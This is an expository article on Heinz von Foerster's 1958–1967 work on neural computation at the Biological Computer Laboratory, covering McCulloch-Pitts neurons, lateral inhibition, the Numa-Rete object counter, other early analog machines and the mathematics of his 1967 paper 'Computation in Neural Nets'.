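# Heinz von Foerster's Work on Neural Computation

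## Von Foerster, his laboratory and the ideas it started from

Heinz von Foerster (1911–2002) was an Austrian American physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He did most of his work on neural computation, the study of how networks of real or artificial nerve cells can calculate, in the decade after 1958, when he founded the Biological Computer Laboratory (BCL) at the University of Illinois in Urbana. He and his students built electronic machines there modeled on nervous tissue, including one that counted objects lying on a grid of photocells. In 1967 he set out a mathematical theory of neural networks in a long paper, "Computation in Neural Nets". He is better known for second-order cybernetics, a later and more philosophical project about the role of the observer.

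### From a theory of forgetting to a laboratory

Von Foerster's interest in the nervous system began with memory. In *Understanding Understanding*, a collection of his papers, von Foerster (2003) recalled first guessing that people forget in proportion to how much they still remember. This would make memory decay exponentially, which did not fit the standard data, the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. As von Foerster understood the experiment, every test of recall also gave the subject a chance to relearn part of the list. He added a term for relearning, and the fit became very good. He then looked for a physical carrier of memory and found that large molecules change state at about the rate at which Ebbinghaus's subjects forgot. The publisher of his book on the theory asked the physicist Erwin Schrödinger for an opinion. Schrödinger did not believe a word of it but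 could find no error in the mathematics, and the book came out in Vienna in 1948.

Schrödinger's reaction seems fair. A curve that fits once its author has added a term is modest evidence, and a shared time constant is even weaker evidence that molecules hold memories. But the book impressed Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist then at the University of Illinois in Chicago. According to Pangaro (2003), in *The Past-Future of Cybernetics*, McCulloch said it was the first time a theoretical approach to memory had matched the measurements. He helped von Foerster get a job in Urbana in 1949 and invited him to present the theory at that year's Macy conference. At these yearly meetings in New York, the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann met with physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists to discuss feedback and circular causation. The group made von Foerster editor of its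 proceedings.

Von Foerster's job in Urbana had nothing to do with this. He worked on electron tubes, very short radio waves and the timing of events that last billionths of a second. In 1957 he took a sabbatical to retrain, spending one semester with McCulloch, who had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and another in Mexico with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. According to Hutchinson's *"Nerve center" of the cybernetic world*, he was struck that large numbers of fairly slow neurons could do huge calculations quickly by working at the same time. Although his background was in fast electronics, he went home to build machines that worked in parallel.

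The BCL opened on 1 January 1958. Von Foerster remembered that its first funding was a little seed money from the sponsors of the tube laboratory, but Hutchinson writes of an Air Force grant. *A Brief History of the BCL*, by Müller, reprints better evidence, the laboratory's own list of sponsors. The first entry is a contract with the US Office of Naval Research, "Toward the Realization of Biological Computers", which began on the day the laboratory opened. An Air Force contract on hearing followed in May 1959. Both services then had enormous budgets for basic research without direct military use, and Müller finds that the BCL never supplied them with a product they used. This funding gave von Foerster unusual freedom but left him vulnerable when the Navy withdrew in 1963.

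In September 1958 von Foerster lectured in Namur, Belgium, on *Some Aspects in the Design of Biological Computers*. Most of the people who would build these computers were graduate students. Asaro's *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s* lists Murray Babcock, Paul Weston and George Zopf from electrical engineering, Crayton Walker from psychology, and Albert Mullin, who studied mathematics and philosophy. McCulloch and the English cybernetician Gordon Pask visited, and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, author of a standard textbook of cybernetics, took up a permanent post in 1961.

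### The formal neuron

The basic component of the laboratory's work was a mathematical model of the nerve cell that McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published in 1943. The model is so simple that one can do logic with it. Von Foerster restates the rules of this formal neuron in his 1967 paper.

Each input fibre is either on (1) or off (0). A fibre may touch the cell at several junctions, which either excite or inhibit it. Write nᵢ for the number of junctions of fibre i, with a plus sign if they excite and a minus sign if they inhibit, and xᵢ for the state of the fibre. The cell also has a threshold θ, a whole number. Its internal state is

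Z = n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + … − θ

and the cell fires if Z is zero or more. If Z is negative it stays silent. The output appears after one fixed delay.

Von Foerster's first example has four fibres with +3, −1, −2 and +1 junctions. With all four on, the sum is +1, so the cell fires at threshold 0 or 1 but not at threshold 2. At threshold 5 it cannot fire, because the two excitatory fibres together supply only 4.

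The case of two fibres, A and B, with one excitatory junction each, shows why logicians took an interest:

| A | B | Sum of inputs | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If "on" stands for "true", the cell computes "A or B" at threshold 1 and "A and B" at threshold 2. It is always on at threshold 0 and always off at threshold 3. The wiring is the same in every column, and only the threshold changes.

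Two inputs have four possible combinations, and a logical function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. With other choices of junctions and threshold, a single formal neuron can compute 14 of them. The exceptions are "either A or B but not both" and its opposite, "A is equivalent to B". The first is impossible because the cell must not fire when both fibres are off, so θ has to be greater than 0. It must fire for A alone and for B alone, so the junction numbers of A and of B must each be at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the cell also fires when both fibres are on, which the function doesn't allow.

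A net of three neurons can compute exclusive or ("A or B, but not both"), which a single neuron cannot. One neuron computes "A and not B" (+1 from A, −1 from B, threshold 1), a second computes "B and not A", and a third takes the "or" of the two. Equivalence also takes three neurons in von Foerster's version. The share of logical functions that a single neuron can compute falls quickly as inputs are added. With three inputs, it cannot compute 152 of the 256 functions.

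McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets have no such gap. Any logical function can be written as an "or" of several "and" clauses, some with negated terms, and built from neurons like those above. Because each neuron delays the signal, a net can also compute functions that depend on time. McCulloch and Pitts illustrated this with an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for only a moment. In von Foerster's construction, one neuron repeats the cold receptor's signal one step later. If the receptor is already off while the repeat is on, the touch was brief, and the signal goes to the "hot" neuron. If both are on, the touch has lasted, and the "cold" neuron fires.

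Von Foerster counted this theorem among the most significant contributions to epistemology in the twentieth century. He quoted von Neumann's interpretation of it, that a suitable finite net can realize anything one can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Building a net this way therefore requires a full description of the task, and nobody had one for a task like seeing an object. The theorem also assumes that every signal is a yes or no and arrives exactly at regular time steps. Von Foerster thought such synchrony was a very special case in real nervous tissue.

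### What two eyes suggested

Physiologists took another approach by studying what actual nerve nets do. Von Foerster relied on the work of Keffer Hartline, who studied the compound eye of the horseshoe crab. This eye consists of many small units called ommatidia, each with its own light receptors. Hartline lit various neighbours of a chosen unit and showed that nearby fibres in the optic stalk inhibit one another. In this process, called lateral inhibition, an active cell weakens the response of the cells beside it. Signals vary in strength, and each unit's response depends on the light it receives minus a share of its neighbours' activity.

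In a row of such units, with bright light on the left half and dim light on the right, each unit deep inside the bright half has strongly active neighbours on both sides, which inhibit it. The last bright unit before the border has only one such neighbour, so it responds more than the other bright units. The first dim unit also has one, while the other dim units have none, so it responds less than they do. The net therefore exaggerates the step in the light. It does this without a central processor to compare the two halves, because every unit acts on its neighbours in the same simple way at once. But von Foerster pointed out that inhibiting an inhibitor has an excitatory effect, so a unit two places away can raise a response, and that in some nets the mutual effects grow without limit.

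The second eye was a frog's, described in the 1959 paper *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* by Jerome Lettvin, Humberto Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts. Pangaro notes that Lettvin and Maturana did the experiments and the writing. As von Foerster reports the findings, the frog's retina detects four features of the image, whatever the general level of light: sharp local edges and contrast, the curved edge of a dark object, the movement of edges, and local dimming caused by movement or by a general darkening.

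This was close to ideal evidence for the BCL. It meant that a retina passes on selected features of a scene, not a point-by-point copy, and that a good deal of computing happens before any signal reaches the brain. It was weaker evidence about wiring, because knowing which features come out of a net doesn't explain how the net extracts them. Von Foerster himself showed in 1967 that nets with quite different structures can respond identically.

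### Self-organization, bionics and preorganization

The laboratory described its aims in three words that now need explaining, and "self-organization" is the hardest to define. Von Foerster traced the laboratory's interest partly to McCulloch's question of how a nervous system built from neurons that sometimes fail to fire organizes itself into something reliable. His own definition came from physics. He opened his talk at a Chicago symposium in May 1959 with a joke: "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder, or entropy, cannot decrease in an isolated system, so a system can only become more orderly at the expense of its surroundings. He therefore used the term for "that part of a system that eats energy and order from its environment."

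To measure order he borrowed a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of information:

R = 1 − H/Hₘ

Here H is the uncertainty about which state the system is in, and Hₘ is the greatest uncertainty its elements would allow. A system with four equally likely states has two bits of uncertainty. If its elements come to constrain one another so that only two of the states still occur, equally often, H falls to one bit and R rises from 0 to ½. On this definition, a system is self-organizing as long as R increases. R can also increase through growth, if new elements raise Hₘ but fit into the existing pattern, so that H stays the same.

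The definition is broad enough to include systems that compute nothing useful. In the same talk, von Foerster described small cubes with magnetized faces that settle into an elaborate structure when shaken in a box. He called this "order from noise", and by his measure the cubes qualify. A rise in R shows that a system has become more orderly, but not whether the order helps it to perceive or do anything.

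Major Jack Steele, an Air Force flight surgeon and psychiatrist, coined the more practical term "bionics" in August 1958 for the science of "systems whose function is based on living systems" or which resemble them. In practice, it meant working out how an organism does something, describing that mathematically and building it. Steele wanted biologists and engineers to learn each other's methods, rather than have biologists merely advise engineers. Von Foerster wrote the preface to the proceedings of the first bionics symposium, held in September 1960.

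"Preorganization" was the BCL's own term, and the most important one for its machines. Asaro traces it to a report that Babcock wrote in 1960, just after the laboratory's symposium on self-organization at Allerton Park, which Asaro dates to June 1960. Hutchinson dates the symposium to June 1961, which would mean the report came first. The idea is that every organism or machine responds to only certain aspects of the world and filters out the rest, and that a designer can build in useful filters before the system begins to adapt. One such filter is the property filter, a fixed network that responds to only one feature of its input, such as an edge or the number of objects present.

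Von Foerster argued that if the designer can settle beforehand which kinds of input matter, the adaptive part of the system has far less to handle. For example, a grid of 400 photocells, each lit or dark, delivers 400 binary digits at a time, while the number of separate objects lying on it can be written in eight. He also preferred filters that repeat one small circuit many times, with each copy influenced only by its near neighbours, as in the crab's eye. He argued that evolution would favour them too, because a genetic command to repeat a proven structure is simple and reliable, whereas a command to change it is risky. The National Science Foundation funded work on such "property detector nets" from March 1961.

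Preorganization fits poorly with self-organization. Evolution supplied the frog's filters, but an engineer supplies a machine's, and so decides in advance what will count as an edge or an object. Asaro remarks that a machine designed to order itself in a predetermined way would be "other-organized". The BCL addressed this by placing fixed filters in front of an adaptive system. The adaptive system still has to find its own order, but among a handful of properties rather than every possible pattern of light and dark.

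## The machines of 1960 to 1963

The BCL's best-known property filter was its object counter, the Numa-Rete. Paul Weston, who joined the laboratory as a half-time research assistant in June 1959, designed it and built it with three helpers. According to Asaro, it cost $1,200 in 1961, and its name combines "number" with *rete*, an anatomical word for a mesh. The smaller version had 12 × 12 photocells and the larger one 20 × 20. Weston published the circuit in Electronics (1961), a trade weekly for engineers. He reported that the larger machine could count up to 40 objects of any shape in 0.2 seconds, even if some lay inside holes in others, as long as they were at least one cell apart.

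### How the Numa-Rete counted

The machine worked by finding out which dark cells belonged together. Under every photocell sat a small transistor circuit, or unit, that added up the currents reaching it. In Weston's relative measure these were:

- +1 from each of the four nearest units (above, below, left and right) that was on
- +1 from a scanning pulse, at the moment when the pulse reached that unit
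- −5 from the unit's own photocell, if light fell on it

The unit turned on if the total was more than ½. In the light it could never turn on, because the five positive currents only cancelled the −5. In the dark it stayed off if nothing else reached it, but a single +1 turned it on.

The scanner sent its pulse to one unit at a time. Pulses to lit units had no effect. When a pulse reached a unit under an object, that unit turned on and sent +1 to its neighbours. Neighbours in the same shadow also turned on and passed the signal further, until every unit in the shadow was on. The spread stopped at the border of the shadow, where the lit units began. The units kept one another on after the pulse had moved away, so each shadow switched only once during a scan. A counter registered the resulting jump in current as one object.

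Suppose a ring lies on the grid with a coin inside it. When the scan reaches the ring, the whole ring turns on, but the lit gap keeps the signal from reaching the coin. The coin stays off until the scan gets there, and then the count rises to two. With a U, the scan may reach the left arm first. The signal runs down that arm and up the other, so the right arm is already on when the scan arrives, and the machine counts the U once. A photograph in Electronics shows four objects on the photocells, one of them inside a loop of another, and the counter showing 4.

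The wiring implies some limits that Weston did not mention. Units had no connection to their diagonal neighbours, so the machine would count a thin slanted object as several if it darkened only cells that met at their corners. The units also alternated between two types of transistor in a checkerboard pattern, and the counter took its signal from only one type, so it could miss an object that shaded only one cell. A finer grid would fix both problems for objects of a given size, but it would not help with moving objects, because the units stayed on until the operator cleared the machine.

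A chain of 20 delay circuits of 10 milliseconds each controlled the scan, so a full scan took 0.2 seconds whether there was one object or 40. Weston wrote that the machine easily outperformed people, while Asaro calls its speed comparable to a person's. Neither gives measurements of human counting. The laboratory also planned versions with 70 × 70 and 400 × 400 photocells but never built them. Asaro calculates that the largest would have counted 20,000 objects a second, which seems optimistic. A 400 × 400 grid has 400 times as many cells as a 20 × 20 grid, and a scanner that visits them one at a time would need much faster circuits to finish in 0.2 seconds.

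### Why counting edges would have failed

Asaro describes the mechanism differently, based on a BCL report from 1960. In his account, each unit doubles the value of its own cell and subtracts the values of the cells on either side. With 1 for a covered cell and 0 for a lit one, the row 0 1 1 1 0 gives −1, 1, 0, 1, −1. (The middle cell, for example, gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.) These results add up to zero, as they do for any object away from the border of the grid, so the machine would have to discard the negative ones. The remaining 1s mark the object's two edges, and dividing the number of edges by two gives the number of objects, which is one here.

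Counting in one row is easy. The difficulty is to combine the rows without counting an object again in every row it crosses. Asaro reproduces a caption from *New Scientist* that suggests a method: find the top and bottom edges in each vertical strip, add up the differences between adjacent strips, and divide by four. Signed differences would always add up to zero, so the caption presumably means absolute ones. For some simple arrangements, the method gives these counts:

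| Arrangement | Edges in successive strips | Sum of differences | Count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid block | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| U | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 2, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring | 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Two blocks, one high on the left, one low on the right | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

A C is a U turned on its side, so the count depends on the object's orientation. In the last row, the second block begins in the next strip after the first block ends, and the method fails even though both blocks are solid and well separated.

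Weston rejected the idea that his machine counted edges. In *Kybernetik in Urbana* (2008), an interview about his years at the laboratory, he told Müggenburg and Hutchinson that this algorithm was "manifestly flawed". The 1960 report may describe an earlier design on paper, but the machine in his article cannot have worked by counting edges. Asaro is right that holes did not affect the count, but he is wrong, at least for Weston's circuit, that the machine treated an image and its negative alike. In the negative of an image of two separate blocks, the dark area around the blocks forms one connected shadow with two holes, so the machine would count one object instead of two.

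### What local detectors can compute

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT later proved that local methods have more fundamental limits. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) is about nets that add up the weighted outputs of many detectors, each responding to only a few points of a picture, and compare the total with a threshold. They proved, among other things, that such a net cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece if every detector covers only a small area.

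The proof uses a figure made of three long parallel bars, with the middle bar joined at each end to either the top bar or the bottom one. If it joins the same bar at both ends, the figure is in two pieces. If it joins different bars, the figure is in one piece. No small detector covers both ends, so each end adds its own amount to the total, whatever the other end looks like. The left end adds a if the middle bar joins the top bar there and b if it joins the bottom one, and the right end adds c or d in the same way. θ is the threshold minus the contribution from the rest of the figure. For the connected figures to pass, a + d and b + c must each be at least θ. For the others to fail, a + c and b + d must each be less than θ. Then a + b + c + d would have to be both at least 2θ and less than 2θ, which is impossible. A single formal neuron cannot compute "either A or B but not both" for the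 same reason.

Local detectors can compute the Euler number, which is the number of objects minus the number of holes. On a grid, it equals the number of dark cells, minus the number of pairs of dark cells that share an edge, plus the number of fully dark 2 × 2 blocks. Three cells in a row give 3 − 2 = 1, and eight cells around a hole give 8 − 8 = 0. Minsky and Papert proved that if the number of points per detector stays fixed as the picture grows, any topological property (one that survives bending and stretching) that the net can compute depends only on the Euler number. A machine that used the Euler number to count objects would correctly count each U or C as one but would count each ring as zero.

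The theorem does not apply to Weston's machine because its signals travel along a shadow from unit to unit for as many steps as needed, rather than passing through only once. Units at opposite ends of a long object can therefore affect each other, though each has only four neighbours.

### Parallel computation and neural nets

Von Foerster often used the Numa-Rete to argue for parallel computation, but Asaro thinks it is ambiguous whether the machine was truly parallel. Asaro describes it as handling all the cells of a row at once but taking the rows in sequence, and he cites a BCL report that describes the sequence as only a way to save money. Weston's circuit, however, needed the sequence in order to count. If all the units received the pulse together, every shadow would turn on at the same moment, and the counter would have no separate jumps to count. Weston therefore sent the pulse to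 one unit at a time, so that only one shadow could switch at a time. The machine determined in parallel which cells belonged to the same object, and then counted the objects one after another.

Weston also insisted that the Numa-Rete was not a neural net. He said people thought it was because they saw long circuit boards with the same parts repeated. But each unit fits the definition of a formal neuron, with five excitatory junctions (one for each neighbour and one for the pulse), five inhibitory ones from its photocell and a threshold of 1. The machine was a neural net if the term covers any net of threshold units, but not if a neural net has to learn or to copy nervous tissue, since its connections never changed and its plan did not come from any animal. It is also a poor example of lateral inhibition, which Asaro associates with it, because Weston's units turned their neighbours on.

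### The Adaptive Reorganizing Automaton

Murray Babcock's machine, the subject of his 1960 dissertation, had connections that did change. Asaro describes it as a set of analog modules that an experimenter could wire together in many ways, including in loops. One type of module was an artificial neuron based on McCulloch and Pitts's model. Another supplied signals when activity in the rest of the net was low. Babcock made these signals random so that the other modules could not adapt to them.

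The connections between neurons ran through a third type of module, the facilitator. It multiplied the signal passing through it by a variable gain, the ratio of outgoing to incoming signal energy. The gain depended on how much signal had passed through over time:

gain at time t = f(∫ signal through the facilitator, up to t)

where f increases with traffic. If a neuron could reach two others and one path happened to carry more signal early on, that path grew stronger and its signals had more effect. Babcock expected "preferred paths" to form in this way, so that the response to an input would depend on the machine's whole history.

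This rule contains no goal or measure of error, so nothing in it separates useful paths from those that are merely heavily used. Asaro considers the machine self-organizing for this reason, but the lack of a goal also makes it hard to say what would count as success. Asaro grants that the automaton measured nothing and performed no needed task, but values it for letting researchers watch self-organization, which in living things is often too fast, too slow or too small to see.

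Babcock showed that one could build connections that strengthened with use. The larger plan was to let one automaton observe the outputs of another and modify them, which Asaro calls self-recognition. Asaro explains how this could work but reports no experiment in which it did. Weston remembered the available technology as barely adequate for simulating even a very naive model of the neuron, and the laboratory could simulate little beyond the conditioned reflex. He also recalled long arguments with a fellow student, Ron Swallow, who was convinced that higher intelligence needed no other building block.

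### The Dynamic Signal Analyzer

The third machine was an electronic model of the basilar membrane, a strip in the inner ear that helps to separate sounds by frequency. Babcock, R. J. Erikson and D. M. Neill built it under an Air Force contract that ran from May 1959 to October 1961. Mathematically, such a separation is a Fourier transform, which expresses a sound as a sum of pure tones of various strengths. The machine did this with a bank of similar filters tuned to regularly spaced frequencies, all working at once.

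A bank of filters gives a blurred picture because a pure tone also excites the filters tuned to nearby frequencies. Seven neighbouring filters might give 0, 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, 0. Doubling each value and subtracting the values on either side gives 0, −1, 4, −1, 0 for the five inner filters, so only the filter nearest the tone stands out. This operation approximates the second derivative with its sign reversed. Asaro's account of the Numa-Rete describes the same calculation, applied to photocells instead of frequencies. One oscilloscope displayed the second derivative of the spectrum and another displayed the fourth, which sharpens the spectrum twice. A third could show the direct output of any chosen filters.

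According to Asaro, the analyzer was good at picking out and sharpening the fundamental, the lowest tone of a sound, while the sound was still going on. It was the only one of the three machines that did something an engineer might have needed. It was also meant to match speech sounds with patterns on the oscilloscopes. After testing it, the laboratory sent it to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Weston told Asaro that he did not know what experiments the Air Force did with it.

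The contract also called for a check on current theories of hearing, but the analyzer was weak evidence for them. A machine built according to a theory can show that the proposed mechanism would sharpen a sound, but not that the ear uses it. Asaro adds in a note that, as he understands it, researchers have since changed their view of how the inner ear sharpens sound.

### Demonstrations, money and the digital computer

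The historian Jan Müggenburg argues in *Book Announcement*, an English summary of his German book about the machines, that BCL members built them to appear "lively" to an observer. According to Bogner's review of the book, *Jan Klaus Müggenburg* (2019), Müggenburg presents von Foerster as a kind of conjurer, whose demonstrations relied on spectators not knowing what was inside the machines.

The Numa-Rete fits this description in part. Weston took it to a public exhibition in Springfield, the state capital, where passers-by tried to fool it by placing objects inside the holes of other objects. They failed and credited the machine with some intelligence, which Weston thought quite wrong. Von Foerster later claimed that von Neumann had been among those who tried, but von Neumann died in 1957, before the laboratory opened. Still, the machine really did count. Weston built machines to prove that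 the laboratory's theories described something real, and letting skeptics try awkward objects is a fair way to test a counter. Nobody could test the automaton this way, because no particular response would have been wrong.

Weston had published his circuit partly in the hope that a manufacturer would use it. Several engineers wrote to him, but by his account none understood the principle, and no manufacturer used the circuit. The Numa-Rete therefore still depended on the Office of Naval Research when the Navy ended its support. Asaro calls the decision sudden and unexpected but does not explain it. Work on the larger counters stopped, and von Foerster's final report on the contract is dated 31 December 1963. The Air Force continued to fund other research at the BCL, with the help of a program officer, Rowena Swanson, whom Weston remembered as the laboratory's "great friend and protector".

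Analog machines also faced competition from digital simulations, which dominated the conferences on self-organization and bionics by the middle and late 1960s. An experimenter could adjust an analog machine directly, which Asaro counts as an advantage. But another laboratory that wanted to extend the work had to spend months building its own copy, and two handmade copies of a machine like Babcock's might behave quite differently. A program on paper or magnetic tape would run on any similar computer with little change. Digital computers were also becoming cheaper and more reliable because business and government were investing heavily in them.

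After 1964 Weston turned from pattern recognition to programs that could handle ordinary language. In the interview by Weston and colleagues, he explained that recognizing patterns, however accurately, would not account for what people do with them, since the same stimulus can produce different perceptions depending on what happened before. His 1970 doctoral thesis described a way of storing many interlinked facts in a computer's memory, which he tested by having a digital computer solve a logic puzzle about the crew and passengers of a train.

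## The 1967 paper: how a net of simple elements computes

"Computation in Neural Nets" appeared in 1967 in the first issue of *Currents in Modern Biology*, a journal later renamed *BioSystems*. In the paper, von Foerster tried to work out in general how a net's wiring and the behavior of its elements together determine what the net computes.

Von Foerster began by counting the possible nets of n elements. There are n² ordered pairs, including each element paired with itself, and in each pair the first element either acts on the second or does not. That makes 2^(n²) possible nets. Ten elements allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. (The 2003 reprint gives this number in full, but with three digits missing and another one wrong.) For 100 elements, the number has more than 3,000 digits. Nobody can examine so many nets one by one, so he considered only kinds of wiring that seemed to occur in real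 nervous tissue.

Repetition greatly reduces the number of choices needed to describe a net. Specifying the wiring of 100 elements takes 10,000 yes-or-no choices. If the elements are arranged in ten blocks of ten, von Foerster's formula gives only 1,000. The formula understates the reduction because it includes separate choices for every block. If each block is a copy of the first, 100 choices and an instruction to repeat them are enough.

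### Connections and elements

Von Foerster recorded the wiring in a connection matrix, a table with one row and one column for every element. A 1 in row 5, column 3 means that element 5 acts on element 3, and a 0 means that it doesn't. An element whose column is all 0s only sends signals, like a light receptor, and one whose row is all 0s only receives them, like a muscle fibre. A net made only of these two kinds is an action net, and signals cross it once. In an interaction net every element both sends and receives, so a signal can return to where it started. Replacing the 1s with other numbers shows the strength of each connection, with negative numbers for inhibition.

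The matrix leaves open what an element does with its inputs. A formal neuron deals only in on and off, but in sensory nerves the rate of the pulses carries the strength of a stimulus. To cover both cases, von Foerster proposed an "integrating element". Each pulse at an excitatory junction adds an amount q₀ of a hypothetical agent, each pulse at an inhibitory junction removes as much, and the agent decays at a rate λ. If S is the number of excitatory pulses per second minus the number of inhibitory ones, the amount q of the agent changes as

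dq/dt = Sq₀ − λq

The element fires when q reaches a critical amount q*, and then starts again from zero. If S is less than λq*/q₀, decay cancels the supply before q gets that far, and the element never fires. With x for the input as a multiple of this threshold and y for the firing rate in units of λ, the solution is

y = 1 / ln(x / (x − 1))

This gives 1.44 for x = 2, 4.48 for x = 5 and 9.49 for x = 10, so even a little above the threshold, the output rises by almost the same amount as the input.

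A real neuron also needs a short rest after each pulse. Von Foerster corrected the formula for this with a number μ, which is λ times the combined length of the pulse and the rest. At μ = 0 the element is linear above its threshold. Around μ = 0.2 its output grows roughly as the logarithm of its input, and at higher values it comes closer to all-or-nothing behavior. He called the all-or-nothing behavior at μ = 0.5 "almost perfect", which is generous, since by his own formula the output still nearly doubles as x goes from 3 to 10. Even so, the element shows that one mechanism can produce both "analog" and "digital" signals, and that a neuron need not be either by nature.

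### Lateral inhibition without loops

The simplest net in the paper that does something useful is an action net of linear elements with the weights −1, 2, −1. Each receiving element doubles the signal of the receptor directly opposite and subtracts those on either side, as the laboratory's sound analyzer did with its filters. A bar of light on seven receptors gives:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
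| Light | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Response | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

Only the edges remain. The weights add up to zero, so even light produces no response, however bright it is.

An even gradient also disappears, except at its ends. Light of 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 gives 0, 0, −1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, if the light stays at 3 beyond the last receptor. People looking at such a gradient see Mach bands, a dark one where it begins and a bright one where it ends. Hartline's Nobel lecture, *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* (1967), describes the same effect in the horseshoe crab. When he masked every receptor but one and moved the pattern slowly across the eye, the firing rate followed the actual light. With the mask off, the rate had a minimum and a maximum where the bands would be. The crab's units keep firing in even light, though more slowly, so complete cancellation exaggerates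 what this eye does.

Every element in the net has the same weights, so if the bar moves one place to the right, the pattern of responses does too. Von Foerster called this invariance to translation, although only the pattern's shape stays the same, since different elements now produce it. Recognizing the bar wherever it lies takes a further step, such as counting the positive responses, which gives two in either position.

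He then considered what happens when the output of one action net feeds another. If two layers each have the weights −1, 2, −1, an element in the last layer receives the signal of the receptor opposite it by three routes: straight through both layers (2 × 2 = 4), and out to a neighbour on either side and back (−1 × −1 = 1 each). These add up to 6. The same calculation for the other receptors gives the weights 1, −4, 6, −4, 1, and a single layer with those weights would respond identically. In general, a cascade of any finite number of linear layers is equivalent to one layer whose matrix is the product of theirs. The theorem fails if elements between the layers have thresholds, because the sums then no longer pass through unchanged.

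### Lateral inhibition with loops

In the crab's eye the units inhibit one another directly. Von Foerster worked through a small interaction net of this kind, with four elements at the corners of a square, each connected to its two neighbours but not to the opposite corner. If s is the stimulus from outside and r the response, the first element follows

r₁ = s₁ + a(r₂ + r₄)

and the others follow the same rule. A negative a means inhibition. Since r₁ depends on r₂ and r₄, which themselves depend on r₁, one has to solve the four equations together. For a stimulus of 1 to the first element alone, they give

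r₁ = (1 − 2a²) / (1 − 4a²)

r₂ = r₄ = a / (1 − 4a²)

r₃ = 2a² / (1 − 4a²)

With a = −0.3, the responses, in order around the square, are about 1.28, −0.47, 0.28 and −0.47. The third response is positive, although no connection in the net is excitatory, because the first element inhibits the two elements that inhibit the third.

A neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second, but the negative numbers make sense as changes from a steady background. If all four elements receive a stimulus of 4, each responds with 2.5. Adding 1 to the first element's stimulus changes the responses to 3.78, 2.03, 2.78 and 2.03. These are all possible firing rates, and the third element's response has risen. Without the background, real neurons would respond with 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first element's neighbours would already be silent, so their firing rates could not fall and the third element would gain nothing.

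Von Foerster did not pursue this problem, but two researchers in Tübingen had done so five years earlier. Reichardt and Mac Ginitie (1962), in *Zur Theorie der lateralen Inhibition*, studied a model of the crab's eye in which fibres fall silent when their inhibition exceeds their excitation. Each silent fibre changes the effective structure of the net, so no single matrix describes it for every stimulus. Hartline found a further departure from linearity. A unit firing below a certain rate does not inhibit its neighbours at all. His equation for unit p is therefore

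rₚ = eₚ − Σ Kₚⱼ(rⱼ − r⁰ₚⱼ)

where eₚ is the rate at which the unit would fire alone, Kₚⱼ the strength of inhibition from unit j, and r⁰ₚⱼ the rate at which that inhibition begins. The sum includes only units firing above that rate. Hartline and Ratliff (1958), in *Spatial Summation of Inhibitory Influences in the Eye of Limulus*, applied such equations to three interacting receptors or groups of receptors and accounted quantitatively for the effects they had measured. Von Foerster's linear version is a fair approximation as long as every unit is firing well above its threshold.

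His equations break down at a = ½ and a = −½, where 1 − 4a² is zero. At +½ each element receives half of each neighbour's activity, so an even pattern of activity sustains itself and any steady stimulus adds to it without limit. At −½ a pattern that alternates between plus and minus round the square also sustains itself. Von Foerster concluded that inhibition does not guarantee stability. This is true of his equations, but if elements could not go below zero, their activity would not grow without limit under inhibition, because none could exceed its own stimulus. At a = −0.6, for example, with a stimulus of 1 to all four, two opposite elements would settle at 1 and hold the other two at zero.

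He also thought the equations were very hard to solve. He estimated that n elements would require n³ × n! operations and wrote that even fast computers would fail beyond about 50 elements, whereas the crab does the job in a couple of milliseconds. His estimate assumes an extremely inefficient method. Ordinary elimination, which removes the unknowns one at a time, takes roughly n³ operations, or 125,000 for 50 elements, which a computer of the 1960s could manage. The crab's eye is still an impressive parallel device, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage over computers.

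### Why behavior does not reveal wiring

The solution for the square gives every response as a weighted sum of the four stimuli. An action net with four receptors, four separate receiving elements and no loops could have exactly these weights. This is an example of the paper's second equivalence theorem: any stable interaction net of m linear elements has the same responses as some action net of 2m elements.

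The reverse holds only in some cases. In an interaction net of this kind, one can always calculate the stimulus from the responses, since s₁ = r₁ − a(r₂ + r₄), and likewise for the other elements. The net can therefore sharpen a pattern without losing any information about it. The −1, 2, −1 net, closed into a ring, gives zero under uniform light of any brightness, so one can't calculate the brightness from its responses, and no linear interaction net can match it. A property filter is supposed to discard most of its input, so a linear net without loops is the better candidate for one.

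Von Foerster drew a warning for physiologists from these theorems. A net's wiring and the behavior of its elements together determine its responses, but knowing the responses and either one of these still leaves a whole class of possibilities for the other. He applied this to Hartline's discovery. An action net behind the receptors would explain the inhibition equally well, and only the anatomy, which shows no such net, rules it out.

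The anatomical evidence for loops is good. Hartline reported that the inhibitory fibres branch off from the units' own output fibres, and that cutting the bundles running sideways between units abolishes the inhibition. The theorem also covers only steady responses. An interaction net takes time to settle as signals go round, so recordings of how a response develops could give some evidence of loops, although an action net with suitable delays might produce the same pattern.

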